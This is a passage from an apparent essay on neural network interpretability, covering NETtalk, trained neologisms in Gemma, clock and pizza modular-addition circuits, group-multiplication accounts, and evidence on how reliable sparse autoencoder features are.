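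Vowels and consonants fell into completely separate branches. The vowels were grouped next by letter, whereas the consonants were grouped more by how similar they sounded. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random starting weights. The final weights were completely different, but the trees were the same apart from some details.

"Vowel" and "consonant" are ordinary terms for describing pronunciation, so the patterns in the hidden layer can be described in the task's terms even though most single units cannot. The three networks also agree, so the division is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, the tree sorts pairings of letters and sounds without dividing the network into parts or assigning an operation to any of them.

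Because the averaging combines all the words in which "a" has its short sound into one list, the tree also cannot show how the network uses the neighbouring letters to tell "have" from "gave", which is what an explanation most needs to show. The researchers damaged the network by changing all the weights at random. This showed how robust the network was, but not how its pronunciation would change if someone altered only the pattern that separates vowels from consonants.

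The division between vowels and consonants may also have come from the way Sejnowski and Rosenberg coded the output sounds. They coded each sound by how a speaker makes it. The codes for vowels included the height of the tongue (high, medium or low), and those for consonants included a type such as "stop" or "nasal". Since the network had to produce different kinds of code for vowels and consonants, it is not surprising that its hidden activity separated them. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* provides some evidence against this explanation, describing an analysis in which the vowels were arranged by height and place of articulation even though no articulatory properties had been used. If so, the network had learned at least some of this structure from the relation between spelling and sound.

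The clusters would hardly satisfy a critic such as Green, since they leave most of NETtalk's hidden units without a single meaning. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that researchers should look for functional groupings of cells, not at individual neurons or synapses. That is a reasonable place to look, but researchers must still explain what a stable pattern does, even when it has a familiar name. An explanation doesn't have to share the task's vocabulary, since chemists explained fermentation in unfamiliar terms. Sharing it is also not enough, because NETtalk's clusters had familiar names and the network's steps were still unknown.

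Other networks of the period fit existing terms less neatly. *Learning the hidden structure of speech* describes networks that learned to recognise speech sounds. Some of their units matched the distinction between vowels and consonants, while others responded to "novel and nonstandard" properties. A researcher who accepted only established phonetic terms would have had to leave those other units out or label them poorly.

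### New words for what networks represent

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that poor labels are a general problem. Their premise is that people and machines form different concepts, and they propose inventing words for the machines' concepts. One of their examples is a unit that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it the "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume that it tracks exactly what they mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that what it tracks may differ from sentiment in ways nobody has yet examined.

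They consider the objection that people can already describe anything by combining existing words. They accept that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. This makes their claim weaker than their title suggests. On this view, people can already express the ideas but lack short words for them. Similarly, chemists can describe "decarboxylation" in several words, but would find it tedious to do so at every step.

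Their demonstration adds a new word to the language model Gemma. They keep the rest of the model fixed and train only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word when it enters the model, until prompts containing the word tend to produce the desired kind of reply. In one test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance of finding the right number was only about 20%. A word trained to produce varied replies raised that chance sharply. With another word, Gemma met requests for long answers much more often.

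Both words convey human ideas to the model. To convey one of the model's ideas to people, the researchers trained a word on replies that Gemma had rated highly. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely good" replies, Gemma gave the results an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" replies. The "not good" replies included refusals to answer, so people could learn something about what Gemma rates poorly, but they did so by reading the replies and describing them in ordinary English. The experiment also shows that a new input can change the model's behaviour, but it doesn't identify a part inside the model that produces that behaviour.

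A follow-up study tested how well ordinary English can capture such words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple kinds of reply and then asked Gemma what the words meant. Gemma described a word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Since a model can invent such descriptions, the researchers put each one into a prompt in place of the new word to see whether it had the same effect. (A second model had first condensed Gemma's answers to a series of questions into one description.)

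The table gives some of the results. A score of 0% means replies were no different from usual, and 100% means they matched the training examples.

| Kind of reply | Trained word | Description in English | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

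On average, descriptions in existing English worked nearly as well as the trained words. This is only weak evidence against the idea that our vocabulary cannot express what such words mean, because the researchers had chosen kinds of reply that were easy to describe in English. The failure with "like" is perhaps more informative, because that habit is simple to state, yet the description built from Gemma's answers did not reproduce it well.

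The study also found "machine-only synonyms". When asked for synonyms of a word trained to produce single-sentence replies, Gemma suggested "lack", which hardly any English speaker would take as a request for brevity. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, the same request cut the median reply from 37 sentences to 4.

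### Learnable and unintelligible terms

A decomposition can explain a network's behaviour without describing the parts in the same terms as the task. The task's terms are still a useful place to start, since they are familiar, easy to test and sometimes fit. But when they don't fit, researchers should be free to look for others, as the chemists did.

However, not every new term makes a part intelligible. Anyone can learn that the word "lack" shortens a model's replies, and can use it for that purpose. Knowing this effect is enough to meet the causal requirement, but someone who knows only this cannot say why the word has that effect or whether it would work on a third model, so each new case needs a new test. "Decarboxylation" was also once an unfamiliar term, but a chemist can define it using things already understood, recognise it in a reaction never seen before, and explain how it helps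 to turn sugar into alcohol. A vocabulary is learnable in the relevant sense if people can come to use it in these ways. Even waves of different frequencies can therefore serve as parts of a network that adds numbers, provided that someone can follow how combining the waves gives the sum.

Whether a term is learnable also depends on who is learning it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can learn, with help, what lies just beyond their present understanding. They cite work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program stronger than any human player, and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. A beginner would probably not have learned the concepts from the same lessons. Still, it is enough for the contribution requirement that a few experts can follow what a part does, even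 if nobody else can.

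## What does an explanation with intelligible parts look like?

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add modulo 113 and found that it does this by combining waves. Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers, dividing by 113 and keeping the remainder. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with one layer of attention heads followed by 512 hidden units. It scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

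The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. It soon answered those pairs correctly but kept failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The network cannot have memorised answers to pairs outside its training data, so it must have learned a general method.

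### Adding numbers with waves

The network first turns each input number into a list of 128 activations. Nanda and colleagues looked for a pattern in these lists using the Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves. With 113 inputs there are 56 possible frequencies. Only six were noticeably present in the lists, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

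A wave of frequency k amounts to placing the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, each k/113 of a full turn further on than the one before. The cosine of a number's angle gives its horizontal position, and the sine gives its vertical position. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network adds a and b in four steps, where w stands for 2πk/113:

1. For each of the five frequencies, it turns a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles, wa and wb.
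2. It multiplies these and combines the products to get the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b:
   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. It adds up the scores from the five frequencies.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct remainder. No step has to divide by 113, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point.

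We can check the method by hand with 7 in place of 113. Take the inputs 3 and 5, which add up to 8, so the answer should be 1. With k = 1, the number 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, while 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.20 − (−0.42) = 0.62 and a sine of −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78. That is the position of 1 on the circle, which 8 shares. The score for each candidate is cos(2πk(8 − c)/7):

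| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer scores about 0.38 higher than the next-best answers, 0 and 2, which are its neighbours on the circle. With k = 2, the numbers sit in a different order and the next-best answers are 4 and 5, so adding the two scores increases the margin to about 1.60. This also explains why the real network uses several frequencies, since with 113 numbers on a circle, a single frequency would give the correct answer a margin of only about 0.0015.

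### Removing the waves

The weights support this account. The weights that turn hidden activity into scores can be approximated by ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error under 0.55%. The activity along each direction closely follows the cosine or sine of the sum, as step 2 requires. But a network can contain a pattern without using it, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened and measured the effect on the loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct answer more confidently.

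| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 hidden units with formulas made of waves of one frequency each | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the hidden activity that represent the cosine and sine of a + b | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the hidden activity along the ten directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the hidden activity along the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |

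A loss of 5.27 is worse than the loss from giving all 113 answers an equal chance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also clearly hurt performance, while removing any other frequency did not. Three of the interventions improved performance, which suggests that much of what they removed was noise.

The account also helped to explain the delayed jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do at each stage of training with only the waves, and without them. They found that the wave method took shape gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. The jump came later, as training removed what the network had memorised. Millière and Buckner use this as a case study to show that interpretability can explain how a network learns, as well as how it works once trained.

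### How a cosine becomes a step in addition

A cosine of an input is not a recognisable step in addition. In the small example, it does not identify the number, since 3 and 4 both have a cosine of −0.90. Someone who knew only that removing frequency 42 damages the network would have a part that meets the causal requirement, but would not know why a cosine should help with addition.

The reason is the angle-sum identity in step 2, by which multiplying the right cosines and sines gives the position of the sum. A reader who knows this identity can see what every part does, so the parts become intelligible through a theory of how they combine. This counts against Ylikoski's condition that each part's function must be intelligible in isolation, because nobody could work out what cos(wa) is for without knowing what the network does with it. The vocabulary requirement has a similar problem, since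 calling modular addition a kind of rotation would redescribe the task to suit the parts, as happened with fermentation.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that what networks learn is often "symbolically misaligned" with its subject, meaning that their internal variables are not the natural ones for the domain. He argues that a system can still understand its subject if stable "bridge principles" connect those variables to the subject. Freeborn is writing about what the network understands, but a researcher who wants to understand the network needs a similar connection, which the angle-sum identity provides here.

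Such a theory may not be available for every task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) examines networks trained on other kinds of modular arithmetic, where exact analysis is harder because not every operation has a known algorithm of this sort. It therefore tracks statistics, such as how few frequencies dominate the weights and whether sines or cosines prevail, as one or the other often does in multiplication. These statistics show when a network is learning something regular, but not how it computes the answer.

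### Two ways to use a circle

Step 2 depends on multiplying two inputs, which a single ReLU unit cannot do. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, attribute the multiplication to attention, which can make the effect of one input depend on the other. They named the method above the "clock". To see what a network would do if attention could not multiply, they trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention always gave both inputs equal weight. Both networks learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles, so a researcher who looked no further than the circles would have explained them in the same way.

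The network with fixed attention uses a different method, called the "pizza". It averages the positions of the two inputs, which gives their midpoint, inside the circle. In the example with 7, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4. The midpoint of 0 and 1, which have the same sum modulo 7, lies in the opposite direction. All pairs with this sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and each other sum has its own line. The network therefore has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

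The network can find the sum from the midpoint without multiplying the inputs. The midpoint's angle is either half the sum's angle or half a turn away from that, so the network has to double it. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU units can compute an absolute value. This method uses the same circles as the clock but different mathematics to add the numbers.

The two methods make different predictions. A midpoint close to the centre gives a weak signal, so the pizza method should be less certain about numbers on opposite sides of the circle. In the clock method, only the sum matters. The table applies Zhong and colleagues' formulas to the four pairs that add up to 1 modulo 7, using one frequency, k = 1:

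| Inputs | Distance of midpoint from centre | Lead of correct answer, clock | Lead of correct answer, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

Zhong and colleagues found this difference in the trained networks. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in networks with fixed attention, but not in those with ordinary attention. When they removed all but one circle from each network, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for inputs at certain distances, while the clock network's accuracy was the same at every distance. The full pizza network avoids these failures by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

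A further test compared how slightly moving each input's position changed the scores. If only the midpoint matters, the two effects should be the same. In the clock, the effect of moving one input depends on where the other is. On a measure where 100% means identical effects, the pizza network reached 99.37% and the clock network 33.36%.

After the researchers isolated a single circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, but the clock formula still accounted for about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the clock formula might have taken the 75% fit for a decent approximation with some noise.

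Removing frequencies cannot show which method a network uses either, because both the clock and the pizza depend on waves. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports Nanda and colleagues' algorithm in a recurrent network, a type that processes its inputs in sequence. Interventions on the network's weights showed that its accuracy depends on particular frequencies. This is good evidence that the waves matter, but we would expect the same result from a network that used the pizza method. For Nanda and colleagues' own network, the form of the scores is better evidence of the method than the removals are, because the clock formula, summed over the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the scores' variation.

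Many networks fit neither description. In Zhong and colleagues' main experiments, only about 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the others may have come close. But some networks placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left to analyse later.

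*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that one more abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions. It notes that the earlier findings seemed to have little in common, since simple networks without attention used every available frequency, transformers used far fewer, and different training settings produced different circuits. A shared description could be correct without replacing the detailed ones. For example, the clock and pizza algorithms both score answers with waves, but only an account that mentions the midpoint predicts trouble with inputs on opposite sides of the circle.

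### Three accounts of one kind of network

Clock and pizza are correct accounts of different networks. In another case, three teams gave different but readable accounts of the same kind of network, which has a single hidden layer of ReLU units. Its task is to combine two shuffles of five items into one. There are 120 possible shuffles, and unlike in addition, the order in which two are combined matters. The shuffles form what mathematicians call a group, and combining them is called group multiplication.

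Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained it using representation theory, which assigns each shuffle a matrix (a grid of numbers) so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. In their account, the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them and finds the shuffle that matches the result. The clock is a special case, because each number on the circle corresponds to a rotation matrix of cosines and sines, and multiplying two such matrices gives the angle-sum identity.

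Their evidence was similar to the evidence for modular addition. Two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the hidden activity that matched the main kind of product matrix raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, while removing the activity that matched only the separate inputs had no effect.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every hidden unit sorts shuffles into a few classes (cosets), such as all those that move the first item to the fifth place, and they argue that the units work by elimination.

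For example, one unit tests whether the item in place 1 ends up in place 5. The first shuffle moves the item to some place x, and the second shuffle moves whatever is in some place y to place 5, so the item ends up there only if x and y are the same. The unit assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtracts the number for y from the number for x. If x is 2 and y is 4, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4, so the unit becomes active and rules out every shuffle that would put the item in place 5. If x is 4 and y is 2, the result is −4, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the unit misses this case. Another unit with the signs reversed can detect it. There are 25 combinations of starting and final place, and such tests are enough to identify any shuffle.

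If this account is right and all that matters is whether the total is zero, replacing each ReLU with an absolute value should help, because every unit would then respond to both positive and negative totals. Stander and colleagues tried this on 128 trained networks, and the average loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. Also as predicted, reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. There was no reason to expect the improvement in loss from the matrix account.

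They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well. The scores would match the matrices even if the network were only counting the classes that two shuffles share. They found no sign that the network stored or multiplied matrices, except for the simplest kind, a single number that records whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps. However, Chughtai and colleagues had recovered the product matrices almost exactly from the hidden activity, after choosing suitable directions. Both findings may be right. In the exclusive-or network, an observer can likewise read v from the hidden units, though the network never computes it separately.

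*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) largely reconciled the two accounts. In the main case, the matrices act on four-dimensional space, where they move five evenly spaced vectors onto one another just as the shuffles move five items. A unit that compares two of these vectors will therefore show both the matrix pattern and the class pattern. Both earlier teams had described real properties of the units, but neither had fully explained how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLUs multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues had not shown why the network's particular numbers work, when many other choices would also cancel in the right cases.

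The new account also explains why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size, a pattern Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues point out that the first kind needs a set of only 5 vectors and the second a set of 10. Since a complete circuit needs a unit for every pairing, the first takes at least 25 units and the second at least 100. Across all the kinds of matrix, how often networks learn each one follows the size of its set of vectors rather than the size of the matrix.

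Interventions turned out to be weaker evidence than they had seemed. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the class account could not be right, and got results in the same direction. An incorrect account can therefore pass a series of causal tests, including surprising ones, because it shares some predictions with the correct account.

Wu and colleagues relied instead on a stricter test, in which an account must guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks. The class account gave no guarantee for any of them, but Wu and colleagues warn that this does not refute it, since their way of turning it into a guarantee may have been too pessimistic.

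Wu and colleagues' account has gaps too. All the networks they examined show the patterns that the two earlier teams described, but in many, some pairings of vectors are missing or the units do not fit together as the account requires. They claim to understand only about half of the networks. In the rest, a researcher can say what each unit responds to but not how the units together produce the right shuffle.

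## What is known about a feature that was found by its structure alone?

Nanda and colleagues could recognise the waves in their network because mathematicians had long known how cosines and sines combine. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model continues a contract or a recipe. Researchers who study such models therefore often find the parts first, by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and then try to work out what each of its directions does. Here, "feature" means one of these directions, not the property it may represent.

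### How an SAE finds its features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a layer's activations into a list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into activations:

z = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the list of n activations that the layer produces for one token (a word or a piece of a word). The encoder multiplies x by a weight matrix E, adds a list of biases b, and applies a function f, such as ReLU, that sets most of the results to 0. The result, z, lists m strengths, one for each feature in the dictionary. Each column of the decoder's matrix D is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, then adds the results and a second list of biases, c, to get the reconstruction x̂.

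The dictionary is usually much larger than the layer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with m = 73,728 features on activations with n = 2,304 dimensions from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. About 80 to 320 features were active at a time, depending on the SAE.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the average of this loss over many tokens as small as possible:

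loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared difference between each activation and its reconstruction, summed over the layer. ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the strengths, so it penalises the SAE for using many features or strong ones. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Many recent SAEs, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each token.

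The SAE's loss includes neither the network's output nor its task. This matters in the invented two-unit layer from earlier, which has one unit for French texts and one for dates if we leave out cooking. Suppose that later layers use the first unit to choose the language of the next word and the second to continue the date. A French text with a date gives the activations (1, 1). If the dictionary has one direction for each unit, the SAE needs two features of strength 1, at a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary also contains the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), a single feature of strength 1.41 gives practically the same reconstruction at a penalty of only 1.41λ. When such texts are common and the dictionary has room, training will tend to produce the diagonal feature, even though the network uses the two units only separately.

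### Three things a feature could be

A researcher who reports a new feature could be making any of three claims:

- It is a regularity of the data, because the inputs that activate it have something in common.
- It is a regularity of the activations, because the layer's activity often varies along this direction, and a few such directions describe it well.
- It is a unit of the network's computation, because later parts of the network use the activity along this direction in producing the output.

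The diagonal feature fits the first two descriptions, since the texts that activate it are all French and dated, and the layer's activations often lie along the diagonal. But the later layers use the two units separately, so it does not fit the third description, the only one that would make a feature part of a mechanism.

### What a label adds

An SAE gives each feature a number but no name, so researchers have to label it afterwards. Korznikov and colleagues used a typical procedure, in which they collected up to 15 passages on which each feature was most active and asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". They then collected 50 other passages that activated the feature to varying degrees and 50 random ones that did not. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini had to tell the two sets apart using only the label. The label's score is the proportion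 of passages that this copy classified correctly, so guessing would give about 0.5.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes some alternatives. In "fuzzing", certain tokens in the test passages are marked, and the model judges from the label whether the marks are in the right places. In "simulation", the model predicts how active the feature will be on each token, and the score depends on how well its predictions match the real activity. Simulation takes much more compute.

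A label might fit the passages that activate a feature most strongly but not the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) checked for this by scoring labels on randomly chosen fragments of text, and concluded that its labels' high scores did not come from testing only the strongest examples.

All these scores compare the label with the feature's activity, so they are evidence about which inputs activate the feature. They would be the same if no later layer used it. They are also bad at detecting labels that are too broad. Suppose a feature labelled "watermelon" is active on only half of the texts about watermelons. The 50 random passages will hardly ever mention a watermelon, so the label can still score almost perfectly.

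Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this problem. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it to write 10 similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the proportion of the new passages that also activated it. The test used no label, so a badly worded label could not affect the result.

They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. To make sure that the new passages were not at fault, people compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the new passages that did not activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did.

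Most of the well-labelled features tested responded to similar texts. But Tian and colleagues had excluded nearly 80% of their initial 10,000 features, because those features were rare or became inactive when the passages were shortened. They warn that this selection may favour simpler features. They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of SAE.

One known cause of low sensitivity is "absorption", in which a general feature such as "math" is inactive on texts that activate a more specific one, such as "algebra". In the invented layer, once the diagonal feature handles French texts with dates, the feature for French is active only on French texts without dates. Someone who labelled it "French" from its strongest examples would not notice the gap. A feature may also have low sensitivity because it tracks something narrower than readers can see in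 the examples. In that case, it may be a real regularity with the wrong label.

### Good labels in networks that have learned nothing

If labels revealed what a network has learned, they should score poorly on a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on versions with random weights, which were either the models' weights before training or new ones with the same average and spread as the trained weights. As a control, they also used the trained models but replaced each token's input with fresh random noise every time the token occurred. They then had another language model label 100 features from each SAE and score the labels by fuzzing.

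In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained one. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random models. A random network is useless at predicting text, so neither good labels nor accurate reconstruction can show that a feature is part of a computation the network learned.

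The features may come from the text itself. Any given word or topic is absent from most passages, so each token's input may already be sparse, meaning that it is a sum of a few directions. Multiplying that input by a random matrix replaces each direction with another but leaves the number of terms unchanged. An SAE can then find the new directions, and a language model can label them. The control gave poor results because it destroyed the link between a token and its input. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more. They mention an earlier study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. They think language may differ because its concepts tend to be rare, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be.

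On this evidence, the features of a random network are regularities of the data that survive in the activations. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that the features of a trained network are only such regularities. They found a difference between trained and random models that the label scores did not capture. In trained models, the features of later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models features responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer.

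Korznikov and colleagues did not change the network but made parts of the SAE random. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values; these weights largely determine which inputs activate each feature. In a third, they trained the directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle).

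Korznikov and colleagues measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activations and 1 for a perfect one. With one type of SAE, full training reached 0.85 and the third version reached 0.79. With another type, the average label score was 0.90 for full training and 0.88 for the third version. They conclude that the random versions match fully trained SAEs, and that current tests cannot confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

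The conclusion about the tests is sound, but the third version is much less random than it seems. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be 37 degrees away from it. Such a direction combines 0.8 of the original with 0.6 of a perpendicular direction learned in training. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every useful direction is almost perpendicular to a random one, so training can tilt each feature a long way towards a useful direction. Explained variance fell to 0.58 when the directions were completely fixed, and was 0.60 with a fixed encoder, so learning the directions does help an SAE describe the activations.

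A different test gives better support for their worry. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the feature that best indicated a property of the text, such as its topic, language or sentiment. The best features identified these properties with an accuracy of 0.70, both in the fully trained SAE and when the directions were completely random. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any familiar property by chance. So when a researcher searches a large dictionary and finds a feature that tracks sentiment, this is weak evidence that the network has a part for sentiment.

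### Would another SAE find the same features?

If features are regularities of the activations, we might expect a second SAE to find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize overall similarity, and counted a matched pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too.

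The SAEs trained on Pythia-160M had about 33,000 features each and shared 42% of them. Those trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, had about 131,000 features each and shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine, and about 35% of the features in a given SAE still appeared in none of the others.

Features that appeared in more of the SAEs tended to have better label scores, but some unshared features also had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a quite different label. The feature reflects a regularity in the data, since its label predicts well when it is active. But it is probably not essential to a good description of the activations, because another SAE trained on the same data lacks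 a close match for it.

Earlier results had suggested that features depend less on the random seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier studies, which found that over 90% of features were shared, used smaller dictionaries and ReLU with a sparsity penalty instead of TopK. Their own ReLU SAEs also had more features in common than their TopK SAEs did.

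A larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the disagreement is not random. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The features that rarely reappeared were active less often and contributed much less to the reconstruction. Their labels also tended to describe surface details of the text. For example, 38.9% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% of the labels for stable features.

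Gerasimov and colleagues think that many of the unstable features are different ways of describing the same part of activation space. In the exclusive-or network, the hidden layer's activity could be written in terms of h₁ and h₂ or of u and v. Similarly, two SAEs may both capture activity within the same plane but use different directions to describe it. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen using artificial activations built from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time, but their features for that plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

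In GPT-2, the space covered by one SAE's unstable features also fitted the unstable features of the other SAEs well. This gives the explanation some support, but the space was large, with roughly 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole layer. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that some unstable features may have other causes. Where the explanation is right, the shared space is the regularity in the activations, and the individual features within it depend on the training run.

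Stability also distinguished a trained network from a random one, which label scores could not do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the proportion of stable features fell sharply, but labels could still score highly. A feature that reappears in nearly every run is therefore much better evidence of structure learned in training than a feature with a good label.

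But agreement between SAEs can also come from the way researchers train them. Two SAEs given the same fixed random directions would agree perfectly on their features' directions, but this would not be evidence about the network. Less extreme training choices also affect agreement. In the GPT-2 study, ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK SAEs with similar numbers of active features. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the features in the TopK SAEs were still unstable after ten billion tokens. Pooling features from several SAEs worked better. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the pooled features that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary, which was much more stable than a standard SAE and reconstructed the activations nearly as well.

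The features also change with the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argued from this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that features are not the basic units of a network. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary of that work, features from different dictionaries can also be merged. Paulo and Belrose describe feature splitting, in which one feature in a small SAE becomes several more specific ones in a larger SAE. They also cite the finding that an additional SAE, called a "meta-SAE", can break features down into more specific ones.

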